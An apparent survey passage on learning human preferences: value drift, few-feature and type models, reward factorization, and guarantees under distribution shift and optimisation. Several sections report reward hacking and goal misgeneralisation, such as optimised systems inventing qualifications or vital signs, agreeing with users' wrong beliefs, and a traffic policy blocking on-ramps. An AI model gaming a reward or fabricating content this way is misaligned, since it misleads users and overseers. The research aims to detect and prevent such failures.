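If the dimension is 50 and a person gives ten answers a day while her values change on 4% of questions a year, the assistant should use about the last seven months of answers. Its error stays near 5%, even after another ten years of questions. Asking more often reduces the error, because her values change less between answers, and at 100 answers a day it falls to about 1.5%. But few people would put up with 100 questions a day, and anyone who did might well answer more carelessly.

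Drift also raises the question of whether the assistant should follow the earlier values or the later ones, which no number of answers can settle. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if Maria has changed her mind, but it discounts good earlier data if she is only tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal which has happened, even over many sessions with the same person, and that learners need to ask people for their reasons. For example, Maria may have changed her answer on Thursday because she had tried the commute and hated it, or because her train had been late that morning.

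## How few features or types account for human preferences?

If Maria's values drift, only her recent answers still describe her, so an assistant has to learn her current values from a few answers. It could do so if everyone cared about the same few features and differed only in the weights they gave them, or if people fell into a few types and everyone within a type had nearly the same values. The assistant could then learn the features or types from other people, and would need Maria's answers only to estimate her weights or identify her type.

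### Counting the reasons behind choices

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for common reasons behind choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They kept 18,319 comparisons, leaving out ties, longer conversations and languages other than English. For each one, they asked the language model GPT-4o why the visitor might have preferred the winning answer. GPT-4o gave 4,469 different reasons, which it merged into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons, which together contain more than 89% of the reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

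As a check, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 20 comparisons to each of 50 people, told them which answer had won, and asked them to tick any of six possible explanations. People ticked the reason GPT-4o had given for that comparison more than 70% of the time, and "other reasons" 8.35% of the time. They infer from the 8.35% figure that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of all real human preferences.

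That claim is too strong, because the 50 people were explaining strangers' choices and, apart from "other reasons", could pick only from explanations that GPT-4o had written. Their answers show that these explanations sound plausible, but not that they were the visitors' reasons. The 89% also doesn't measure how well the categories predict choices. We can say Maria wanted clarity if she picks one answer and thoroughness if she picks the other, so being able to explain her choice afterward doesn't help an assistant predict her next one.

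A single category may also need several features to represent it. "Concise", for example, can mean a short piece of code in one conversation and a simple explanation in another.

### Qualities that vary together

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports four dimensions underlying people's ratings of chatbots. In a pilot for the evaluation project HUMAINE, 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, each with a different chatbot, and rated every conversation on 30 qualities. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that explain why ratings rise and fall together. They settled on task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and a combination of trust, ethics and safety. When they tried to separate effectiveness from reasoning, the estimated correlation between the two was 1.006. Since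 a correlation can't exceed 1, they couldn't distinguish these two qualities using the ratings.

But qualities can rise and fall together even if people care about them separately. If every well-paid job in a city also had pleasant colleagues, ratings of pay and colleagues would form a single factor. Maria would still have to weigh good pay against pleasant colleagues if she found a job with only one of them. In the pilot, people who enjoyed a conversation may have rated it highly on everything. Petrova and colleagues accept that their dimensions may leave out some qualities, possibly including humour, creativity and empathy.

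In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model's internal representations instead of ratings. The smallest model they used represents each response as 2,048 numbers. For 550,000 pairs of responses, some judged by people and some by GPT models, they subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the preferred one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and treated each direction as a simple reward function, called a decomposed reward.

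Some of these directions were especially accurate on particular kinds of preference. One picked the right response in 96% of test pairs about humour, compared with 69% for a single reward function trained on the same data. Luck can't explain the 96%, even though it was the best result among 100 directions and the test had only about 80 pairs, because the best of 100 sets of random guesses would score about 64%. Most of the directions that did well were among the first 40.

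Principal component analysis ignores the sign of the differences between preferred and rejected responses, so it would have found the same directions if everyone's preferences had been reversed. The 40 directions therefore show how responses vary, not how many things people care about. People's preferences come in only afterwards, when someone uses their answers to weight each direction.

### Predicting choices with ten dimensions

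*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested more directly whether a few features predict choices that the learner hasn't seen, using moral dilemmas and films. A language model listed reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy and adherence to tradition for dilemmas, and emotional depth and suspense for films. Another model represented each option as 4,096 numbers, and the researchers matched each dimension to a direction in that space. The learner then estimated ten weights for each participant from 20 choices.

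In groups of about 150 people, the named dimensions predicted unseen choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They account for only about 15% of the variation between options. For dilemmas, the ten directions along which options vary most would account for about 26%, but they predicted choices less well than the named dimensions did. How much options vary along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much people care about it.

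The experiment supports the idea that people share some recognisable concerns, but it doesn't show that ten are enough. Twenty choices are too few to estimate thousands of weights, so a short list of concerns may predict best even if people's values depend on many more.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also let some participants strike out reasons that the system had wrongly inferred from their choices. These corrections improved accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but not at all for films, even though people clearly preferred the corrected summaries of their taste in films. So the reasons people endorse for their choices may not help predict what they choose.

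### Values across cultures

Most of this evidence concerns the quality of chatbot answers, which is a narrow part of what people value. An assistant can't infer whether Maria would move abroad for work from the fact that she likes concise answers. Psychologists have looked for a short list of values that covers life as a whole. The best-known list, from Shalom Schwartz's *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

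Schwartz asked people in 20 countries, mostly teachers and students, to rate 56 items as guiding principles in their lives. The ratings placed the values roughly in a circle, where people who gave one value high priority tended to give its neighbours high priority and the values opposite it low priority. Tradition and security, for example, lie opposite stimulation and self-direction. By 2012 Schwartz could cite supporting evidence from 82 countries.

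Schwartz's circular arrangement of values has held up better than his count of ten. In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz analysed a shorter questionnaire that the European Social Survey had used in 20 countries. They could distinguish only seven values, because some neighbouring values were too closely correlated, and they found that average scores weren't strictly comparable across all the countries. Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values. If the values shade into one another, there is no correct number of them, and researchers can divide the circle as finely as their purpose requires.

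This is the broadest evidence that human values have a common structure. An assistant that knows how much Maria values tradition could make a reasonable first guess about her taste for novelty. But the questionnaires measure how important people consider abstract values, not what they choose. Maria and a friend may rate security equally highly and still disagree about whether a job at a start-up is secure enough. To use the ten values as features, a designer would also need data the surveys don't provide on how far each job promotes each value for each person.

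### When consistent people form a cycle

People may also differ in type, and pooling their answers can hide this. Suppose three people compare a concise answer, a thorough one and a funny one:

- Ana's ranking is concise, thorough, funny.
- Ben's ranking is thorough, funny, concise.
- Chloe's ranking is funny, concise, thorough.

Each of them is consistent, but the majority prefers concise to thorough, thorough to funny, and funny to concise, the same kind of cycle that Maria's three criteria produced. A single Bradley–Terry reward function fitted to their pooled answers gives all three responses the same reward. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is always two to one and none of them is indifferent between any two responses.

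Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections and try to undo the pooling. They assume each choice comes from one of up to five hidden components. Each component has its own reward function and follows the Bradley–Terry model, except for a share of random answers.

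Chawla and colleagues mainly study language models, but they also analysed human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They used dilemmas with one pedestrian on each side. The pedestrians came from 50 kinds that differ in features such as age, profession and whether the person is crossing legally. The largest of three components, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, does nearly the reverse and spares doctors and executives. The third has the remaining 15%. They summarise this as 2.57 effective components, where three equally weighted components would count as 3.

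If there were three types of people, two well-chosen answers without mistakes would be enough to identify Maria's type. But the weights are shares of choices, not of people. The data would look the same whether 26% of people always protected status or everyone did so 26% of the time. The components may also reflect a poor fit of the Bradley–Terry model, since the analysis can't separate distinct types from noise that is correlated across comparisons. Chawla and colleagues tested their method's predictions on unseen choices by seven language models, not on the human data.

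One of those models, Gemma 4 31B, had only one component, which resembled the largest human one (correlation 0.68). A designer who used that model as a reference for moral choices would start close to the majority's view and far from the view behind the 26%.

### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal types

Without further assumptions, pooled comparisons don't reveal types at all. Imagine two towns in which everyone ranks jobs A, B and C.

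| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of one half | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| Ranking of the other half | C, B, A | B, C, A |
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody's last choice | B | C |

If each person anonymously compares one pair of jobs, the two towns produce the same data, however many people take part. An assistant that must recommend one job to everybody therefore can't tell that B is the safe compromise in the first town and C in the second. It could tell the towns apart if each person ranked all three jobs, or if each person compared all three pairs and the assistant knew which answers came from the same person.

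Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that in general, pairwise preferences from a mixed group don't identify the types in it, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes three-way feedback as a remedy. But rankings of three aren't always enough, because with four jobs to rank, some different mixtures of rankings match on every set of three. A designer therefore also has to assume that there are few types or that they take a particular form.

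Chawla and colleagues could fit types to pooled pairs only because they assumed a logistic formula within each type, which limits the possible combined frequencies. In simulations on data generated from their own model, the method recovered up to about four types well. These simulations don't show whether real people follow the formula.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave which answer, no method in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate even how much people's rewards vary.

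*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that even for a single question, an equal split among anonymous people who must pick one option has at least three explanations, which call for different responses.

| Explanation of a 50–50 split | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans neither way and answers erratically | 50% | 50% | 0% |
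| There are two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody can choose, so everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If the disagreement is noise, a designer can average it out. If it comes from firm camps, the system should treat the camps differently, and if people can't choose, it should ask more questions or leave the decision open. Asking the same people twice identifies the firm camps, and letting people decline to answer identifies those who can't choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two methods together are enough to measure how much of the disagreement is lasting and how often people have no preference to report. Like earlier methods that repeat questions, theirs assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent.

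In the kidney experiments, one person asked twice about a controversial pair of patients might give conflicting answers about 24% of the time. If a group of such people splits evenly on the pair, two members disagree 50% of the time. About half of that disagreement then comes from lasting differences between people, which would count as noise under a single reward function for the whole group.

### Placing a new person with a few answers

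If a learner knows who gave each answer, it can combine data from many people while preserving the differences between them. One method is reward factorization, which assumes that everyone's reward function is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards, with only the weights varying from person to person. The base rewards form a feature basis that the learner infers from the data.

The method arranges people's answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. If there are six base rewards, six numbers per person and six per question are enough to predict the whole table. The learner fits these numbers to the answers it has. This works only if different people answer some of the same questions, since otherwise the learner can't separate differences between people from differences between questions.

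Once the learner knows the base rewards, a new person's answers quickly narrow down how much weight that person gives each one. Suppose the base rewards are warmth and brevity, and Maria never makes mistakes. She chooses a letter that scores one point higher on warmth and two points lower on brevity than the alternative, so warmth matters more than twice as much to her as brevity. She rejects another letter that scores one point higher on warmth and three points lower on brevity than the alternative, so warmth matters less than three times as much. After these two answers about letters, the learner can predict many of her preferences about emails and reports, provided warmth and brevity are what she cares about there too.

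Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two responses to each of 15 prompts, and the system used these choices to estimate that person's weights. On 15 more prompts, volunteers preferred an answer adapted to their weights over GPT-4o's ordinary answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%). In simulations, 15 questions, each chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty, were as useful as more than 40 random questions.

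This is encouraging for an assistant with little data, though some of the improvement may have come from changes that almost anyone would like. It is weaker evidence about how many dimensions human preferences have, because the base rewards came from people simulated by language models. Each simulated person had two traits from a list covering seven attributes, such as length. The researchers had therefore built in a small number of dimensions, which made the learner very likely to find a small number.

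In another test, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement when the learner had 40 answers per person. That test used prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations with about 1,500 people around the world. Because PRISM's participants didn't judge the same responses, Shenfeld and colleagues had language models supply the overlapping judgments. The number six may therefore reflect how models imitate people more than it reflects people's own preferences. It also depends on how much data each person provides, because a seventh base reward adds another weight to estimate.

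The base rewards are also not unique. Replacing warmth and brevity with "warmth plus brevity" and "warmth minus brevity", and adjusting each person's weights to match, would leave every prediction the same. A good fit can therefore support the claim that two numbers are enough to describe each person's preferences, but not that warmth and brevity are the two things people care about.

A few answers can also leave the weights very uncertain. PRISM's participants average only 5.7 conversations each, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). Their method represents each person by a range of possible weights instead of one best guess, and fills gaps using patterns shared across the population. It predicted preferences better than earlier methods on three benchmarks, including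 for people it hadn't seen in training. Using shared patterns helps most people, but if Maria's values are unusual and she has given only six answers, it may pull the estimate towards values she doesn't hold.

### Features too rare to notice

Methods that look for a few common dimensions tend to miss features that matter only occasionally. Vodrahalli and colleagues dropped every category that appeared in fewer than 1% of comparisons (about 183). That is sensible for predicting ordinary choices, but suppose one in 200 of Maria's answers depends on whether following the advice would be medically dangerous. A reward function that ignores danger, like the earlier rule that left out boredom, could predict almost all of her answers and still do her great harm.

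There is a 93% chance that none of 15 randomly chosen questions involves the danger. Choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help if danger isn't among the base rewards, because the method selects questions only to reduce uncertainty about the weights of features it already has.

The main HUMAINE study, with 23,404 participants, shows how little ordinary conversations can reveal about such features. Participants rated the two chatbots equal on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but equal overall only 10% of the time. Safety may matter a great deal to these people, but a chat about recipes or football rarely tests it. Petrova and colleagues recommend separate tests built around sensitive or high-stakes situations. To choose those situations, researchers have to know what to look for before it appears in the data.

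## Does a guarantee hold in new situations and under optimisation?

A feature that matters in one answer out of 200 hardly affects how well an assistant predicts Maria's answers, but it can determine the outcome when the assistant acts. A PAC guarantee covers new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training cases. This condition can fail because the world changes, for example when Maria starts looking for jobs in Greenland. It can also fail because the assistant maximises a learned reward. The assistant then looks for high-scoring options, which may score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

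### Selecting from the other 1%

Suppose 99% of the letters a language model drafts for Maria are honest and 1% contain an invented qualification. Her reward is 0 for an honest letter and −1 for a dishonest one. The reward model scores every honest letter correctly but gives dishonest ones +1, so it is right about 99% of drafts. If the language model sends a random draft, the letter is dishonest 1% of the time. If it writes 100 drafts and sends the one with the highest score, the letter is dishonest 63% of the time. With 500 drafts, this rises to 99.3%.

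Training has the same effect. If the assistant reweights the language model by e^(η r), as in training with a KL penalty, the share of letters with invented qualifications rises from 2.7% at η = 1 to 60% at η = 5 and 99.6% at η = 10.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model of this shape in *How to post-train on a surrogate* and also measure the effect. They had a language model choose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that a user had said they believed. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. They then optimised it for the approval of a judge, which was the same language model instructed to reward agreement with the user, and the error rate rose to 37.7%.

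Hand-written rewards fail in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible measure of success because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. But a system that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while those on the ramps stood still. It did about 25 times worse on the true measure, total commuting time, than the policy it started from.

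Some reward errors do no harm. If the reward model had wrongly given −1 to 1% of the honest letters, the assistant would have sent others, and Maria would have lost nothing. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Underrating mediocre outputs, for example, can be beneficial because it can keep training from getting stuck on them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can be worse to train on. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model currently writes, training is very slow, however accurate the scores are. The percentage of cases a reward model gets right is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when a system optimises it.

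### When low error implies low regret

A guarantee holds in new situations and under optimisation if the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every output. *PoEM* (2026) uses the fact that swapping one reward for the other then changes the value of any policy by at most ε. The assistant may overrate the policy it chooses by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε, so its regret is at most 2ε.

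Training data limit only the average error. If the average is 0.001 and every possible output makes up at least 1% of the data, the error on any single output is at most 0.1 and the regret at most 0.2. But if the rarest output makes up only one part in 100,000, the limit on regret rises to 200, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the training data cover every situation and action, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. How low it must be depends on the data, and for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are 1,000 bad policies, no two of which ever produce the same output. Whatever the training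 data, at least one of these policies has outputs that make up no more than 0.1% of the data. A reward model can give those outputs the maximum reward and still have an average error of at most 0.1% of the reward range. There are vastly more than 1,000 ways to write a bad letter of a few hundred words, so the error in that case could be far smaller. The paper also shows that penalties for departing from a reference model don't remove the problem in general.

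Dandapanthula and colleagues give a bound that separates the two causes of regret. If the regret counts the KL penalty, it is at most

(η/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error on the labelled outputs.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often an output appears after optimisation to how often it appears among the labelled outputs. The maximum is over all outputs and every policy on a path between the best policy for the learned reward and the best policy for the true reward. In the example with η = 5, 60% of letters contain invented qualifications after training, compared with 1% of the labelled letters, so the factor is 60. If the designer had Maria label equal numbers of both kinds of letter, the factor would fall to 2, and a few labels would make the reward model's mistake obvious.

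The designer doesn't know in advance which letters the reward model overrates, so Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labelling outputs that optimisation might favour. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from all reward functions close to the current judge. It draws each output in proportion to the highest probability that output could have after training on any one of them. In the trivia experiment, labelling 256 of the language model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of the labels only marked correct answers as correct. Labelling 256 answers drawn from the envelope reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

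Another test of the method used clinical notes. The original judge favoured complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a pulse or blood pressure. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight were ordinary notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. The labels came from a stronger language model, not physicians. The theory behind the method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which a designer usually can't verify.

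*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how such training works, mentions an easier precaution: averaging several reward models so that the errors of any one matter less. This helps with errors that differ between the models, but if all of them learned from data with no invented qualifications, they may well share the same mistake.

### Goals that separate only later

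Testing the trained system's behaviour avoids the shift that optimisation causes, but the system may still behave well only in the situations tested. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 simulated careers, and in 999 of them interviews lead to jobs. In the remaining career, it can collect interviews forever without getting an offer. A system that pursues interviews does as well in the 999 careers as one that pursues jobs, so its average score falls short by at most 0.1% of the maximum. Training that stops within 0.1% of the best average can therefore produce either system.

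*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this and shows that a different training objective avoids it. If training minimises regret in the simulated career where the system's regret is highest, the one unusual career counts as much as the other 999 together, and a near-optimal system can't be pursuing interviews. This works only if the simulations include that unusual career.

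Coverage matters again if the designer moves a learned reward function to a new environment and makes a new plan there. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the regret in the new environment by a constant times the average error in the values the system computes for that environment. The constant is ten times as large if the best plan visits some situation 100 times as often as that situation appears in the data used to calculate the average, and it also grows with how far ahead the system has to plan.

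### Learning from a population of requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe what people want as a probability distribution over requirements instead of a single reward function. Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of cases and a threshold for the average loss. For Maria, one requirement might be that at most one in 1,000 letters for medical jobs contains an invented qualification, and another that at most a tenth of letters to start-ups sound stiff. In what they call Aligned-PAC learning, the guarantee concerns the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random, and the aim is to minimise that probability.

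Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. Most of the imitation loss comes from ordinary driving, where it hardly matters whether the car keeps slightly to the left or right. A model that gets better at predicting such details can therefore improve its average loss while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. Separate requirements let the designer give hazards as much weight as ordinary driving. The thresholds keep good ordinary driving from making up for poor handling of hazards, because once the car imitates people well enough on a wide road, further improvement there doesn't count.

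A learner now samples both requirements, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call proxies, and cases within each requirement. Proxy complexity is the number of requirements it needs, and sample complexity is the total number of cases. A system that meets every requirement it trained on may still fail others from the same population. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement a score of 0 if the system's average loss is within the threshold, and otherwise the square of the excess. The misalignment gap is the average score over the whole population minus the average over the training requirements.

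Their validation theorem applies to any finished system, however complicated. With losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, a designer can estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by testing

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements on k = 1/ε cases each,

both rounded up, and doing the same for N random draws from the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 cases each, and about 70,000 cases in all.

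Averaging over 3,506 requirements leaves a random error of at most 0.025. Testing each requirement on only ten cases adds a bias of up to 0.025, because a system that exactly meets a threshold will exceed it in some samples by chance, and the squares of those excesses can't cancel out. Each of the two averages is therefore off by at most 0.05, and their difference by at most 0.1.

This precision is coarse, since a gap of 0.1 could mean that the system violates a tenth of all requirements as badly as possible. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe another estimator whose total number of cases grows only as 1/ε², and prove that no method can do better in general. But its constants are large. With the allocation in their proof, it takes about 4 million cases for ε = 0.1, so it needs fewer cases than the simple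 method only at much finer precision.

A designer who only wants to know whether a system is acceptable needs far less. If the system passes 60 randomly chosen requirements, each tested on 35 cases, the designer can conclude that it violates at most 10% of requirements by more than 0.1, because a worse system would pass all 60 at most 5% of the time. A good system may still fail, since one that only just meets a threshold will often miss it in a sample of 35.

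These tests have an advantage over checking a reward model because the loss depends on what the finished system does in each case, so they include the unusual outputs that optimisation has made common. The loss function must still penalise the bad ones. If the judge scores invented qualifications highly, an assistant that invents them would pass.

The larger assumption is that the designer can sample requirements from the population that matters. If one in 200 requirements in that population concerns medical danger, there is a 74% chance that the 60 sampled requirements include none of these, and the system could then violate all of them and still receive the certificate. The designer can give medical danger more weight, but only after thinking of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements and look for missing ones, but note that it might share the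 blind spots of the system under test. The theorem also applies only to a system that is fixed before the test. If the designer uses the results to improve the system, the next version must be tested on newly sampled requirements.

It is an open question how many training requirements a learner needs in order to satisfy unseen ones. The earlier argument still applies if the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate systems. With a million candidates and exact scores, any candidate that meets 1,680 random requirements violates less than 1% of the rest, with 95% confidence. For a neural network with billions of parameters, the same calculation gives a number too large to be useful. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method for satisfying the training requirements themselves. It repeatedly trains a new model with more weight on the requirements that earlier models failed, then picks one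 of the models at random each time it acts. If training can beat the thresholds by 0.1 on average under any weighting of the requirements, then by their theorem the method needs about 32,000 rounds of training for 1,000 requirements.

### Which restrictions extrapolate

A weighted sum, if it is the correct model, gives the guarantee that extends furthest to new situations. If Maria's reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, her weights are the same in Greenland as in Lisbon, so her answers about jobs in Lisbon can determine the value of jobs in Greenland. This works only if the Lisbon jobs differed in every feature that matters in Greenland. The assistant can't learn from jobs in Lisbon how much she minds a winter without daylight. A small error in a weight also causes a larger error in the estimated value when the feature itself is larger. If the assistant knows the weight on an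 hour of commuting to within 0.1, its estimate can be off by 0.2 for a two-hour commute and by 0.6 for a six-hour one.

A formula that is nearly right in familiar situations can be badly wrong in new ones. Suppose the burden of a commute is the square of its length in hours. For commutes of up to an hour, a straight line fits this to within 0.125, and noisy answers may not show the difference. At six hours, the line gives a burden of 5.9, but the true burden is 36. Li and colleagues, whose theorem assumes a linear reward, warn that anyone who applies it where safety matters may underestimate the errors if they don't allow for the model being wrong.

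Smoothness helps only near the data. In the earlier example with L = 1, Maria's rating of 0.7 for one job narrowed down the value of jobs close to it. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a job at distance 0.7 could have any reward in that range.

Even near the data, smoothness may not be enough when mistakes are irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can act or ask a mentor, and that never finds out how risky its actions were. They prove that an agent that rarely asks can still be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

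For example, suppose situations lie along a line with 10,000 equal stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The agent faces a million situations and asks the mentor 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 stretches. It guesses wrong in about half of them and so takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

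Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated. The agent learns which policies in the class match the mentor, and asks the mentor whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of situations grows, the agent's total added risk and the share of situations in which it asks both fall to zero, but they can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound on the added risk takes eight times as many situations if one measurement describes each situation, and about two trillion times as many if 20 do.

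A finite list of candidate values supports extrapolation only if the observed cases distinguish between the candidates. If two candidates agree about every job in Lisbon but disagree about Greenland, the assistant can't choose between them however many answers it gets about Lisbon. Assuming that Maria's values have a short description doesn't solve this, because "she wants interviews" and "she wants jobs" are both short and may both fit every answer so far. De Font-Reaulx's answer to the value generalization problem is to derive Maria's other values from her basic ones, but the same difficulty arises because the assistant would first have to pick the right basic values.

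### Stopping when the candidates disagree

An assistant can at least notice when its remaining candidates disagree, and stop. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) introduced a guarantee of this kind, called PQ learning. The learner gets questions with answers from the old source and questions without answers from the new one, and may decline to answer. It must rarely be wrong on the new questions it answers, and must rarely decline old ones. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for classes of bounded VC dimension, provided that they can be learned efficiently when only one kind of answer is noisy. The guarantee holds for any new source, even one that never overlaps with the old, though the learner may then have to decline every new question.

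Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the idea to behaviour over many steps. Their learner has a finite list of policies, an expert's demonstrations in the old environment, and records of the situations the expert passed through in the new one, but not the expert's actions there. It picks one policy that fits the demonstrations, and a small group of others that also fit and whose disagreement with the first would stop the learner in time on most of the new records. It then follows the first policy until any member of the group would act differently, and stops. The number of demonstrations needed for N policies is of order log N / ε², ignoring further logarithms, and doesn't depend directly on the number of steps. For a million policies, their formula gives about 2.1 million demonstrations and as many records to keep both the rate of stopping in the old environment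 and the regret in the new one (as a share of the greatest possible cost) below 10%.

Simplified versions worked with only 30 demonstrations. In a task of swinging up a pendulum, Goel and colleagues made the pendulum 40% heavier and let the expert take over whenever the learner stopped. These takeovers closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the learner and the expert. With the original pendulum, the learner stopped in only 2.4% of runs. For a simulated walking robot whose motors had lost 60% of their torque, takeovers closed 51% of the gap. But when a single shove disturbed the robot at the start, they brought no improvement, because the situations that followed looked familiar and didn't trigger a stop.

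The guarantee doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the new environment, and if that environment is very different from the old one, the learner can stop almost every time. The guarantee also requires records of the expert in the new environment, and Maria can't supply records of a career in Greenland before she goes there.
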